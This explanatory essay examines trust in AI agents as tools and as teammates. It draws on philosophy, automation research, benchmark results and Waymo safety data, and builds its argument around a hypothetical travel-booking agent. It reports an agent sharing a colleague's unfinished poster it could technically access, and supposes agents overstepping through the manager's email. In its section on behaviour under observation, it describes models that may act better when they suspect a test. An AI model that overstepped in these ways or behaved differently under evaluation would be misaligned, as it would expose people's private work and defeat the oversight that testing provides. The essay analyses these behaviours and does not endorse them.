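# Trust in AI systems as tools and as teammates

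## What trust, reliance, tool and teammate mean

Trust in AI systems is studied in philosophy, psychology and human factors, the branch of engineering concerned with how people work with machines. Much of the early research was about when operators should leave automation, such as autopilots and factory controllers, to run and when they should step in. The research now also covers AI agents, which carry out a sequence of actions towards a goal without a person specifying each step. People have generally trusted ordinary computers because the machines had done the same job correctly before. The central question is whether that is a good enough reason to trust a system that works out for itself how to do the job, and what other reason there could be.

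To illustrate the difference, suppose a manager is taking six colleagues to a conference. She has a spreadsheet that adds up the fares and hotel bills, and an AI agent that she has told to book the trip, with a budget of $12,000, a company card and access to her email. The spreadsheet has one job, and anyone with a calculator can work out the correct total beforehand. The agent's job has no single right answer. A direct flight costs more than one with a change, and a refundable fare is worth the extra money only if somebody falls ill. One colleague wants a hotel next to the venue and another would rather stay somewhere cheap, and the manager has mentioned none of this to the agent.

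The agent's *discretion* consists of the choices about means, priorities and limits that the manager leaves to it. Its *competence* is its ability to do the task, here finding flights, filling in forms and paying. A very competent agent could still use its discretion badly, for instance by spending the whole $12,000 because nobody asked it to save any. *Monitoring* is the time and effort the manager puts into checking the work. She can check the spreadsheet in a minute, but to check the agent properly she would have to look up the flights it passed over, which is most of the work she wanted to avoid.

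OpenAI already sells agents of this kind. On December 2, 2026, it opened Dots, personal assistants inside ChatGPT, to subscribers who pay $20 a month. Dots browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). They can keep working after the user closes the app, and US subscribers can approve purchases through a ChatGPT Wallet (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a television that drops in price a few weeks after the user bought it. The Dot detects the drop, checks the store's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. Approving a purchase is a narrow form of monitoring, because the user sees what the Dot chose but may never see the alternatives.

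### Reliance and trust

Reliance is the simpler idea. Ferrario (2025), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, uses the philosopher Sanford Goldberg's definition, in which relying on something to behave in a certain way means acting on the supposition that it will. People can rely on a person, an artefact or a natural process, such as a ticket seller, a microwave door or the tide. The manager relies on the spreadsheet when she sends its total to the finance office without adding up the column herself. She relies on the agent when she tells her colleagues to turn up at the airport, and she can do so even if she has doubts about it.

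Trust is harder to define. Philosophers mostly start from trust between people, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as the model for other kinds, including trust in AI. The common formula is that trust involves "reliance, plus some extra factor" (Katherine Hawley, quoted in Ferrario). One reason to think there is an extra factor is that people react differently when trust fails than when mere reliance does. Immanuel Kant kept such regular habits that his neighbours used him as a clock. Baier (1986) observes in *Trust and Antitrust* that if he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. A friend who had promised to wake them and then slept in would have let them down.

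Accounts of trust differ on what this factor is. Annette Baier argues that it is goodwill. You trust people when you depend on their goodwill towards you and accept that you could be harmed if it runs out. Hawley, whose account is set out in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, argues that it is commitment. You rely on people to do what they have committed themselves to doing, whatever their motives. Russell Hardin, in a passage that the archival research project InterPARES Trust quotes, argues that it is the trusted party's own interest in serving your interests, which comes from wanting the relationship to continue.

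These accounts can disagree about a single case. Suppose a human assistant books the manager's conference trip. If he dislikes her but has promised to do it, on Hawley's account she can trust him to book it, while on Baier's she is only relying on him. If he works for a travel agency and hopes for her company's business next year, Hardin's account fits best. Each account also has counterexamples. Ferrario points out that a small child trusts a parent without assessing anybody's interests, and that professionals often trust one another's skills with little thought of goodwill. Richard Holton's confidence trickster relies on the victim's goodwill without trusting the victim.

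If an AI agent takes the assistant's place, we have to ask whether a program can have goodwill, make a commitment or want to keep a customer. Some philosophers think it can do none of these things and conclude that people can only rely on AI. Others use a less demanding notion of trust. Paul Faulkner, for example, separates affective trust, which includes the expectation that others *ought* to be dependable, from predictive trust, which is relying on them and believing that they will be. A manager could have predictive trust in the agent or in the spreadsheet. If either failed her, she would have reason to be disappointed but not to feel betrayed.

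Baier's account also explains why discretion matters so much. She describes trust as a three-place relation, in which one person trusts another with something valued and the other has some discretion in looking after it. A trustworthy person can usually tell the limits of that discretion without a list. A babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better purple and paints it has acted in an untrustworthy way, even if the intention was kind. The booking agent would overstep in a similar way if it noticed that the conference began early and wrote to the organisers from the manager's account to ask for a later start. In *Trust*, her later Tanner Lectures, Baier names two beliefs behind the willingness to give others such discretion, one in their goodwill and one in their competence.

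Monitoring is hard to reconcile with trust. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who trusts another person to drive straight home after work but then secretly follows the car to make sure, at which point the trust seems to be gone. Trust can survive a little checking or a sensible precaution such as extra insurance, but philosophers have not settled how much is too much. The manager also has a practical problem, because the agent saves her very little if she has to check every booking, but checking none exposes her to whatever it does with the card.

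### How psychologists define trust

Psychologists and engineers want a definition of trust they can measure, and the ones they use do not require the trusted thing to have a will. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, which can be a person or a piece of automation, "will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation involves uncertainty and vulnerability. They describe the most widely used definition as the one in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, expecting that the party will do something that matters to the truster, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that party".

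The two fields use the word reliance differently. In the philosophers' formula, reliance is part of trust. For Lee and See, trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, and trust influences reliance but doesn't determine it. A person's beliefs about a system shape their trust, which shapes their intention to act, but something often prevents them from acting on that intention. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but leave it off because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. People can also rely on a system more than their stated trust would suggest. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) describes a cross-cultural study in which participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet revised their judgements to a similar degree after advice from either.

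Lee and See group the grounds for trusting automation into three categories. *Performance* is what the system does and has done, including its reliability, or how often it does what it is supposed to do. *Process* is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. *Purpose* is what its designers meant it for and whether people are using it for that. They match these, in order, with the qualities that Mayer and colleagues identified as the grounds for trusting people. *Ability* is skill in the relevant area, *integrity* is adherence to principles that the truster accepts, and *benevolence* is how far the trusted party's motives align with the truster's. In each case, trust depends on how the truster perceives these qualities.

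| Lee and See | Mayer and colleagues | A reason to trust the spreadsheet | A reason to trust the booking agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Ability | Its past totals were right | Its past trips ran smoothly and within budget |
| Process | Integrity | The formula adds the whole column | It follows the travel policy and reports what it spent |
| Purpose | Benevolence | Its makers built it to do sums | It looks for what suits the team, and does not favour a hotel chain that pays its developer |

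The match is weakest in the last row. The purpose of an autopilot or a spreadsheet is the one its designer gave it, and Lee and See expected operators to trust a machine's purpose if somebody had told them what it was for. A system with discretion also has dispositions of its own, meaning that it tends to pursue some ends over others when its instructions don't settle what to do. The manager could know exactly what the developer intended and still not know how the agent will weigh her colleagues' sleep against the price of a dawn flight.

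People judge machines on more than performance. Everett and colleagues separate performance trust from moral trust, which concerns whether a system seems ethical and sincere. Moral trust in this sense describes how a person judges the system, so the system need not be a moral agent. How much each kind of trust counts depends on the system. In a comparison of 20 AI systems that they cite, performance was the stronger indicator of overall trust for Google Maps, and morality was the stronger indicator for autonomous killer drones. A booking agent probably falls between the two.

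### Trusting and having good reason to trust

Researchers can use experiments and surveys to find out what makes people trust a system, but asking people will not show whether they have good reason to trust it. Everett and colleagues distinguish perceived trustworthiness from actual trustworthiness, and a system can have either without the other. Engineers can build a safe and reliable system, but they cannot guarantee that users will trust it, because users judge it by limited and sometimes irrelevant cues. For instance, the evidence is mixed on whether people trust a system more when they can see how it reaches its results.

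Lee and See use the term *calibration* for the fit between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. Too much trust and too little can both do harm. When a navigation system malfunctioned on the cruise ship Royal Majesty, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills trusted too little and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Good calibration also depends on the task. The manager may have excellent reasons to trust the agent with train tickets and none to trust it with visa applications, so a single overall level of trust would be wrong for one or the other.

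Trust is *justified* when the person has good reasons for it, regardless of how they feel. A manager might feel at ease with the agent because its messages are warm and well written, but that is little evidence that it makes bookings correctly. She might also feel nervous about an agent that deserves more trust.

### Tools and teammates

A spreadsheet is a *tool* because its user sets the goal and the steps, and can specify the correct output in advance. A *teammate* shares a goal with people, works interdependently with them and chooses some of the steps itself. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) draws on research that includes both interdependence and shared goals, but the term is used more loosely in practice. The paper cites a review by Hughes and Habli of 53 experiments on human-AI teaming, nearly half of which studied something closer to an assistant,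 with one user who always acted first. Hughes and Habli also emphasize duration, since real teams last for more than one interaction. By that standard, an agent that books a single trip is hardly a teammate, but one that handles a team's travel all year and remembers who dislikes early flights comes closer.

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman prefers to call AI systems tools or "AI-infused supertools" rather than teammates. He argues that the teammate metaphor leads designers to imitate human abilities instead of using what computers do differently, and that it plays down human responsibility. *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024), a review of the debate, finds that this position has many supporters but is not the majority view.

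*Beyond the Dichotomy of Tool vs. Teammate*, presented at the BritCHI conference in London in November 2026, suggests that some of the disagreement comes from people answering different questions. The *functional* question is what the system does: which tasks it performs, which decisions it supports and how independently it works. The *normative* question is what role people should give it, including who stays accountable and how much control humans keep. The *experiential* question is how people perceive the system and behave towards it. RC Trust, a German research centre, summarises the argument in *Tool or Team-Mate?*.

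The booking agent could easily get three different answers. Functionally, it does much of what a human travel coordinator would do. The company might still require the agent to get approval before spending more than $500, and hold the manager responsible for anything it buys. As for experience, one colleague may thank it for the aisle seat while another thinks of it as a booking form.

Qadri and colleagues found much the same spread of reactions in a real deployment. Their Team Agent worked in more than 20 teams at a large technology company over five months. Its functions gave it a good claim to be a teammate, since it had its own account, took part in group chats, and could file bug reports and schedule meetings without being asked. One team gave it a name and female pronouns. A user on another team said, "My teammates are humans", and others described it as a "talkative intern" or a "failing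 apprentice". These remarks come from interviews with 17 people, whom the researchers picked partly for their differing attitudes, so they show the range of reactions but not how common each one was. The developers had also instructed the agent to be friendly so that people would treat it as a teammate. Some of what users felt about it therefore came from its tone, which the developers could have changed without affecting how well it did the work.

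Even people who found the agent useful wanted limits on it. It had tagged a vice president in 16 separate engineering bugs. It had also posted a link to a colleague's unfinished poster, which was in a shared folder but which she did not want anyone to see yet. The agent had permission to open the file, but a human colleague would probably have understood that this was not permission to share it. The interviewees thought such a system should start with much less freedom than it is technically able to use, and earn more over time.

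## Why a track record is enough for ordinary computers and may not be for AI collaborators

The manager's spreadsheet has added up the costs of every earlier trip correctly, which is a good reason to rely on it for the next one. She can also rely on it because she knows how addition works, and the formula applies the same rule to new figures. People easily overlook this knowledge of the rule because, with ordinary computers, it nearly always accompanies a good track record. With AI systems, this knowledge is often missing, and philosophers disagree about how much that matters.

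### How people justify relying on instruments

*Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* (Duede, 2022) divides scientific instruments by what produces their output. Some depend on a physical process. The column in a thermometer rises because mercury expands as it warms. In a Geiger counter, a particle of ionizing radiation knocks an electron loose in a tube of gas under high voltage. That electron frees others, and as long as the voltage is high enough, the cascade has to produce a charge, which the device can detect.

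Users of such instruments don't need to understand the physics. Seventeenth-century astronomers could not explain how their lenses magnified, yet Galileo kept improving his telescopes, and alchemists tested acids with litmus centuries before anyone knew about pH. They needed good reason to think that some causal process connected the world to the reading, and to know the conditions under which it worked. Once careful tests have established those conditions, the laws of physics keep the instrument reliable within them.

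Other instruments, such as calculators and computer simulations, carry out a procedure. A simulation of a double pendulum, for example, approximates the solution to equations that nobody can solve exactly, using methods that mathematicians have justified. No one could check every step in practice, but each step is of a known kind, and people could do the whole calculation by hand if they had enough time.

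Someone who knows the procedure can also work out where it will fail. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) gives the example of the first Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up about 37 seconds after launch. Its engineers had reused software that worked well on the Ariane 4. The new rocket's horizontal velocity produced a number too large for the space the program had set aside, and the guidance system failed. The software's excellent track record was misleading, but the limit was in the code, and a formal check of the program against the new flight path would have found it.

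### Duede's argument about deep learning

A deep learning model is a large network of simple mathematical units. A training process repeatedly adjusts the strength of the connections between units until the network's outputs match a set of examples, so engineers do not write the model's rules themselves. The language models behind current AI agents are deep learning models, although Duede was writing about the ones scientists use to classify and predict. He asks what justifies scientists in believing such a model is reliable, and argues that none of the familiar justifications works.

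He first considers whether past success justifies trust. The record of deep learning in general is little help, since nobody has counted the failed attempts, and even a full count wouldn't help us judge a particular model. That model's own record is more useful. Engineers hold back some of their data during training and then test the model on it. If the model scores well, they expect it to do well on new data from the same source.

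Duede gives two reasons why this expectation can go wrong. Training can produce many different models that score equally well on the test but behave differently in use, a problem researchers call *underspecification*. Real-world data also often has fat tails, so extreme or odd cases turn up much more often than they would under a normal distribution. These cases are so varied that even a large test will miss some.

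A well-known image classifier illustrates the first problem. It was supposed to tell huskies from wolves, but it relied on snow in the background. If every wolf in a test set stands in snow, a classifier that uses snow and one that uses fur will get the same score. The score gives no reason to prefer either, although only the one that uses fur will recognise a wolf where there is no snow.

Engineers could throw out the snow classifier if they could see what rule it followed, but deep learning models are *opaque*. Although engineers can read every number in the network, they generally can't translate those numbers into rules about wolves, so they can't tell in advance where the rules will fail.

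Duede then considers whether a model might be reliable in the way a thermometer is. A thermometer is reliable because a law of nature guarantees that mercury expands when heated. A chain of physical causes also leads from the wolf through the camera and computer to the model's label, but the model's reliability does not come from that chain. The output depends on a mathematical function that training happened to produce, and no law of nature guarantees that the function gives the right label.

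A deep learning model resembles a calculator or a simulation in that it carries out a procedure and engineers know all of the arithmetic. But to justify relying on a simulation, engineers also need to know what principles the arithmetic puts into practice and when those principles apply, and they know neither for a deep learning model. Tools for explaining models mostly give *local* explanations, which concern one output at a time. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, describe a tool applied to a model that had classed a 23-year-old man as a low earner despite his large capital gains. The tool attributed the result mainly to his marital status, relationship and education, and not to his ethnicity or country of origin. This is useful for understanding his case, but it doesn't provide a general rule for predicting which other people the model will get wrong.

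The remaining possibility is that people could believe a model as they believe an expert. Suppose a mathematician tells a physicist that a theorem is true. The physicist may be unable to follow the proof, but she knows the mathematician is well regarded and other mathematicians have reviewed the work. On Duede's account, these facts count because somebody competent has examined the proof. The mathematician's reputation, which is a kind of track record, could not justify believing the theorem by itself. Duede is willing to suppose that a deep learning model has reasons for its outputs, but nobody can examine them, so the people vouching for the model have neither seen the evidence nor heard from anyone who has.

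This part of the argument needs updating because current models write out their reasoning in ordinary language, which is sometimes enough to justify trusting the result. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem came with a proof that a computer could check, and a correct proof is equally good however the model found it. Duede allows for such cases, saying opacity stops mattering when people can verify the output independently.

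The reasons an AI collaborator writes down may not be what produced its answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 recent models on elementary questions and found 132 cases in which a model made a mistake in a simple text procedure. In 42 of them, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then gave a different final answer. The smallest models made most of the mistakes. Still, a manager who reads why her agent chose the airport hotel should be aware that the explanation may not be what led to the choice.

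Critics of this argument point out that people are opaque too. Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, argues that scientists manage their dependence on one another through relationships between people who can take responsibility, and that reliance on an opaque AI system is blind by comparison. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, replies that scientists can take responsibility for what an opaque system does, and that Koskinen overlooks how similar human and AI opacity are. Peters is right that nobody inspects a colleague's neurons, but Duede's comparison doesn't depend on anyone doing so, because scientists publish their evidence and reasoning along with their claims, and others can check both. The difference is smaller for experts who go by intuition, such as a dealer who can spot a fake painting but can't say how.

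Duede thinks scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, but that the justification will be of a new kind, based on experiments that study the models themselves. He leaves open how reliable any given model is. His claim is that people lack the background knowledge about these models that, with a thermometer, lets them trust future readings because past ones were good.

### What a clean test record can show

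Suppose, for illustration, that a developer gives the booking agent 1,000 test trips and it makes no serious mistakes. If the agent fails on a proportion *p* of trips, and each trip's outcome is independent of the others, the chance of a clean run is (1 − *p*)^1000. That chance is 5% when *p* is about 0.3%, and smaller when *p* is higher. Statisticians therefore call 0.3% a 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

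Now suppose that 2% of real trips are of a kind the test lacked, perhaps because a traveller needs a visa, and that the agent gets 20% of those wrong. The other 98% of trips could still have a failure rate of up to 0.3%. The overall rate could then be as high as

0.98 × 0.3% + 0.02 × 20% ≈ 0.69%

which is more than double what the test suggested. Most of it comes from trips the developer never tried. A longer test of the same kind would hardly help. After 100,000 clean trips, the upper bound for the familiar ones would drop to about 0.003%, but the overall rate could still be just over 0.4%.

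The test would have been much better if the developer had drawn the 1,000 trips at random from real use. About 20 of them would have involved the missing kind, and the chance of a clean run would have been under 2%. But a new product has no real use to draw from. People also change what they ask for once they find that an agent is good at something, so a sample of last year's requests may not look like next year's.

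### Four assumptions behind the estimate

The 0.3% figure describes the agent's future performance only if four assumptions hold. All of them are easy to accept for a spreadsheet.

| Assumption | The spreadsheet | The booking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Real tasks resemble the test | Every task is a column of numbers | It chooses its own steps, and they can lead to websites and requests that the test never included |
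| The system stays the same | The formula changes only if somebody edits it | The developer can replace the underlying model without changing the product's name |
| It behaves the same when observed | The sum is the same whoever is watching | Its output depends on the context, which may contain signs of a test |
| People can define success in advance | The correct total | The best trip depends on preferences that nobody wrote down |

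#### Tasks that resemble the test

Kelly and colleagues at Google designed their benchmark to test whether models that can do a simple task do it every time. They wrote 136 families of four closely related questions. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Each model tried each question six times, without tools.

On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly. The researchers then calculated how often a model would be right on 16 tries in a row, four on each question in a family. The average for the same five models fell to 86%, and the best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92%. All five could get at least one of the 16 right in every family, so they could do these kinds of task, but not consistently.

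A model that was right 97% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, would get all 16 tries right only about 61% of the time. The leading models did much better than that because their errors were concentrated on particular questions. When one of the top 12 models failed anywhere in a family, it usually failed on just one of the four questions and got the other three right on all six tries. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same question. The models got it wrong in 78 of 108 attempts, but made only 11 errors in 324 attempts at the other three. The researchers had written all four questions to require the same skill at the same level of difficulty, so a tester who had used only the other three would have had little reason to worry about this one.

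These figures overstate how often the models would fail in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. People also make mistakes on such tasks. Individual human raters answered about 91% of the original questions correctly, and nobody measured how consistent they would have been over 16 tries. The pattern of failures is stronger evidence, because it means that tasks that look alike to people may differ for a model.

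Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has a much longer record than any benchmark can provide. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's figures for more than 270 million autonomous miles up to June 2026, in which its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse. Outside researchers also found a large advantage. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people, over roughly 50 million miles.

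The size of the advantage varies by city. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo's cars crashed 76% less often than people did in Phoenix and 71% less often in Los Angeles, but that the gap in San Francisco was only 35%, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). A passenger in San Francisco who relied on the Phoenix figure would considerably overestimate the benefit.

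On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, another Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Six days after the construction incident, California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide. Waymo had also paused these rides in the spring after similar incidents, then made changes and began bringing them back in late July. The company said the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

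Waymo began offering freeway trips to passengers in California only in November 2025, so it probably drove most of the 270 million miles on other kinds of road. Those miles are an excellent reason to take a Waymo across Phoenix, but much weaker evidence that it can handle a closed freeway lane.

The assumption holds less well for a booking agent than for a car. A car has to deal with whatever is on the road, but it can do only a few kinds of things. An agent with an email account and a company card can choose to negotiate with a hotel or ask a colleague for her passport number, and each choice affects which situations it faces next. A developer would have to predict the agent's choices to test it in all of those situations.

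#### A system that stays the same

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that Waymo's record is hard to interpret because its software and vehicles keep changing. A car on the road today may behave differently from the ones that drove many of those miles, so the record could understate its safety as easily as overstate it.

Language models change even faster. Kelly and colleagues finished collecting their questions in late July 2026 and published their results in November. Of the 18 models they tested, 16 came out between those dates. By November, Google had also retired one of the models they used to write the questions and was sending requests for it to its successor. A company with a year's experience of the old model would have been relying on a different one.

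New versions of a model can differ a lot from old ones. On the measure that requires 16 correct tries in a row, Anthropic's Claude Fable rose from 50% in version 5.1 to 74% in version 5.2. The new version could still fail at tasks the old one did well, and you can't tell which ones from the old version's record. Performance also depends on settings. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 81% when it was set to reason at length and 63% when it was set to reason briefly. An agent that remembers its users can also change without any update, because its behavior depends on what it has stored.

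#### Behaviour under observation

A thermometer gives the same reading whether or not it is being tested, but a language model's output depends on everything in its input, which can include clues that a request is a test, such as invented names or a hotel with no reviews. Some current models have shown signs of suspecting that they were being tested. An agent could compare ten fares when a request looked like a test and otherwise take the first one it found. Its record over 1,000 test trips would be spotless, and more tests would not expose the difference unless the agent could not tell them from real requests.

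#### Success that people can define in advance

Before anyone can count failures, they have to decide what a failure is. This took a surprising amount of work even for *Humanity's First Exam*, whose original questions took people a minute or two. At one stage the researchers had 251 families of questions in which at least three out of four people could answer the original. They audited these and threw out 115 because a question was ambiguous, the official answer or the grading was unsound, or a variant had changed the task.

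A measure can also leave out something important. Waymo's headline figures count crashes, so a car that enters a construction closure without hitting anything adds crash-free miles to the record, although regulators regarded this behaviour as an "imminent hazard to public safety".

An agent with an open-ended goal is even harder to test. It could arrange the conference trip on budget and on time and still put one colleague on a dawn flight the morning after her daughter's wedding. Another manager might accept that flight to save $400. The developer cannot write a correct answer for the test, because it depends on who is travelling and what they care about. Until somebody decides what counts as a bad trip, the agent has no definite failure rate for a test to estimate.

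### Replies from philosophers who accept opaque systems

Durán defends *computational reliabilism*, the view that people are justified in believing an algorithm's output if a reliable process produced it, even if nobody can see how the algorithm works. He and Pozzi doubt that transparency would do better. A tool that explains an opaque model could be biased or mistaken too, so people would need a second tool to check the first, and a third to check the second.

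The process that has to be reliable includes more than the algorithm. Durán lists three types of indicator for judging whether that process is reliable. The first is technical performance, which covers accuracy and how well the system tolerates a change of setting. The second is the science built into the system, such as how its designers turned a concept or theory into code. The third is social, and includes clinical trials, attempts to replicate results and open debate about the quality of the outputs.

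These indicators make computational reliabilism more demanding than a count of past successes. Durán discusses a network that two researchers trained to identify criminals from photographs of faces, with a reported accuracy of about 95%. The network contained no theory of crime, and it achieved that accuracy almost entirely by matching facial features between the training and testing photographs. Durán concludes that accuracy was the wrong indicator of the network's reliability. Here he is close to Duede, who also doesn't think a high score is sufficient by itself.

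Much of Durán's paper answers an objection from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who held that a single serious mistake can be reason to stop regarding an algorithm as reliable, even if it barely changes the success rate. For instance, a face-recognition system with an almost perfect record might place an innocent person at a crime scene. Durán replies that the kind of error matters. If the system repeats the mistake when run again under similar conditions, the fault is probably systematic. Otherwise, the mistake may have been bad luck, and people can go on relying on the system.

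The repeated attempts in *Humanity's First Exam* are a check of this kind. About half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the rest came from questions it sometimes got right. By Durán's test, failing a question all six times points to a systematic fault. The intermittent failures are harder to dismiss as bad luck when they happen this often.

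Durán proposes that reliability should be conditional when errors are systematic. A system that recognises uncovered faces may fail when people wear surgical masks. Its users should then suspend their judgement that it is reliable until the masks come off or the developers have adapted it. People treat their eyesight in a similar way, trusting it on a clear day but not in fog. This directly addresses the worry that real tasks may not resemble the test. It also extends to updates, since users could suspend judgement about a new version until someone has tested it.

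The rule only helps people who notice that conditions have changed. A mask is easy to see, but nobody looking at the four spatial questions would have picked out the one that 15 models got wrong. Durán discusses a similar case involving NarxCare, an American system that scores patients' risk of misusing opioids. It flagged a woman as a likely drug-seeker because her pets' prescriptions were listed under her name. Nobody had thought of pets, so nobody knew to watch for their prescriptions. For such cases, he would rely on social scrutiny, such as doctors checking the patient's history when the system flags something serious.

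Social scrutiny also partly addresses goals that people cannot define in advance, because a community can judge afterwards whether an output is acceptable. But monitoring takes time, and Durán accepts that checking every output would defeat the purpose of having the system. His proposals help less with agents that behave differently when observed. If an agent behaves well whenever a request looks like a test, repeating the test will produce the same good behaviour. Repetition is also a poor check on an agent that acts in the world, since the manager can't buy seven plane tickets twice to see whether a mistake recurs.

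In *Trust, Explainability and AI*, Baron (2025) accepts that some kinds of trust require an explanation of why the trusted party acts as it does, but he thinks only the kinds that don't require one are appropriate for AI. In *AI, reliability and trust* (2025), an interview on the Australian radio program Philosopher's Zone, he explains that doctors can measure a diagnostic system's accuracy without looking inside it. They can compare its diagnoses with the diseases patients turn out to have, and can do this for patients in America, Australia and Europe.

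In Baron's most striking example, someone finds an alien device in a field. It recommends recipes, and the finder keeps using it and liking the results. No one can explain the device, even in principle, yet it seems perfectly reasonable to keep relying on it. He thinks an explanation would make reliance easier but isn't strictly necessary.

Baron therefore claims that people can appropriately trust an unexplainable system if they have a sound inductive basis, meaning good enough evidence from past performance. Ning Fan replied in *Explainability Is Necessary for AI's Trustworthiness* that opacity makes these systems inappropriate objects of trust. Robertson (2025) defends Baron in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, arguing that the case for trusting unexplainable systems is stronger than Fan allows.

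Baron seems to be right that an explanation is not always necessary. Galileo, for example, could not have explained his telescope. Most of the difficulty lies in meeting the condition that the inductive basis be sound, which for a booking agent depends on the four assumptions. Baron's demand for accuracy across many different cases addresses whether real tasks resemble the test. It is good advice and would reduce the 2% of trips that the developer missed, but nobody could be sure that none remained.

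The recipe device also shows that people can recognize success without defining it in advance. The finder can tell whether a dinner is good by tasting it, and the manager can judge a hotel once her colleagues have slept there. But she cannot judge the cheaper flight that the agent passed over and never mentioned, and a decision about somebody's health or career may take years to prove good or bad.

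The example takes the other two assumptions for granted. The alien device is the same object every evening, with no developer to update it, and nothing suggests that it performs better on trial than in regular use. If someone swapped it for a lookalike, the finder would have to start again. The telescope was also consistent, since its glass bent light the same way every night, even though its users could not explain how it worked.

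Baron describes one form of appropriate trust as giving a system *discretionary authority*, much as people give a lawyer power of attorney. The user expects the system to work as its makers have said it should. The makers of a booking agent can promise that it will stay within budget, but not that it will weigh a colleague's sleep against $400 as the manager would, because they do not know what she would do. For choices like that, she can judge the agent by how it has handled similar ones. When a new choice is unlike the old ones, she needs some other reason to expect a good decision, such as a match between the agent's aims and her own.

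## The view that AI systems can be relied on but not trusted

Some philosophers think a manager can rely on her AI booking agent, as she relies on a lift or a spreadsheet, but cannot trust it, because software cannot take part in a relationship of trust. They use *trust* in the philosophical sense of reliance plus an extra factor, usually an expectation about why the trusted party will do what it is relied on to do.

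Two of the main statements of this view respond to guidelines for "trustworthy AI" that a group of experts advising the European Commission published in 2019. The guidelines apply "trustworthy" both to the technology and to the people and organisations behind it. Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) does not object to trusting the people, but argues that trusting the technology is a mistake.

### Feelings and responsibility

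Ryan compares what he calls rational, affective and normative theories of trust, which share three conditions. The truster is confident that the other party will do something, believes it is competent to do it, and will be worse off if it fails. Ryan accepts that all three can hold when the other party is an AI. The manager may be confident that the agent will book the trip, it may be very good at booking trips, and she will have seven stranded travellers if it gets the dates wrong.

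The affective theories also require the trusted party to act out of goodwill. A friend should keep your secret mainly because he cares about you, rather than because he fears being caught gossiping. He must also be moved by your reliance on him. Ryan argues that only something that can feel can be moved in this way. Developers could give a system goals and program it to imitate emotion, but its decisions would not matter to it.

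On the normative theories, the trusted party also has an obligation. People expect it to meet that obligation and can fairly blame it if it doesn't. It must also recognise when honouring someone's trust would be wrong. Ryan gives the example of a friend who asks you to keep a secret, then tells you he has a kidnapped politician in his basement. On these theories only a morally responsible agent can be trustworthy, and Ryan thinks AI cannot be one. He says that if a self-driving car crashed because of a fault in its decision-making, it would be absurd for the manufacturer to excuse itself by saying the car had decided for itself.

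The remaining theories are the rational ones, on which trusting someone means predicting that they will deliver. AI satisfies these theories, but Ryan argues that they describe reliance, not trust. He borrows an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter, in which a sexist employer treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. The women can predict that he will keep treating them well, so a rational theory would say they can trust him. Ryan finds this plainly wrong. He also cites Onora O'Neill's observation that people sometimes trust beyond the evidence, for example when they make a peace treaty with a side that has broken its word before. Two competent people who see the same evidence should agree on how reliable someone is, but one may trust that person and the other may not.

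Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, describe a problem for anyone who wants to keep the Commission's phrase "trustworthy AI". If trust is only a matter of evidence, it is hard to say how trustworthy AI differs from reliable AI. If trust depends on goodwill, critics can call the phrase a category error.

Parts of Ryan's argument are out of date. He limited it to narrow AI, meaning systems for specific or limited tasks, because he thought anything more general was speculative. But an agent that compares flights, writes to hotels and follows up on refunds is hard to call narrow. He also denied that AI has feelings, partly because it acts on criteria and rules that its designers put in. The behaviour of current language models, however, comes largely from training. A trained system may feel nothing either, but he would need a different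 reason for saying so. His point about responsibility has held up better because it depends much less on how the system works.

Ferrario's earlier paper *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* (2024) makes the more general complaint that Ryan applies standards from human relationships to machines without explaining why they should carry over. It notes that philosophers don't even agree about trust between people.

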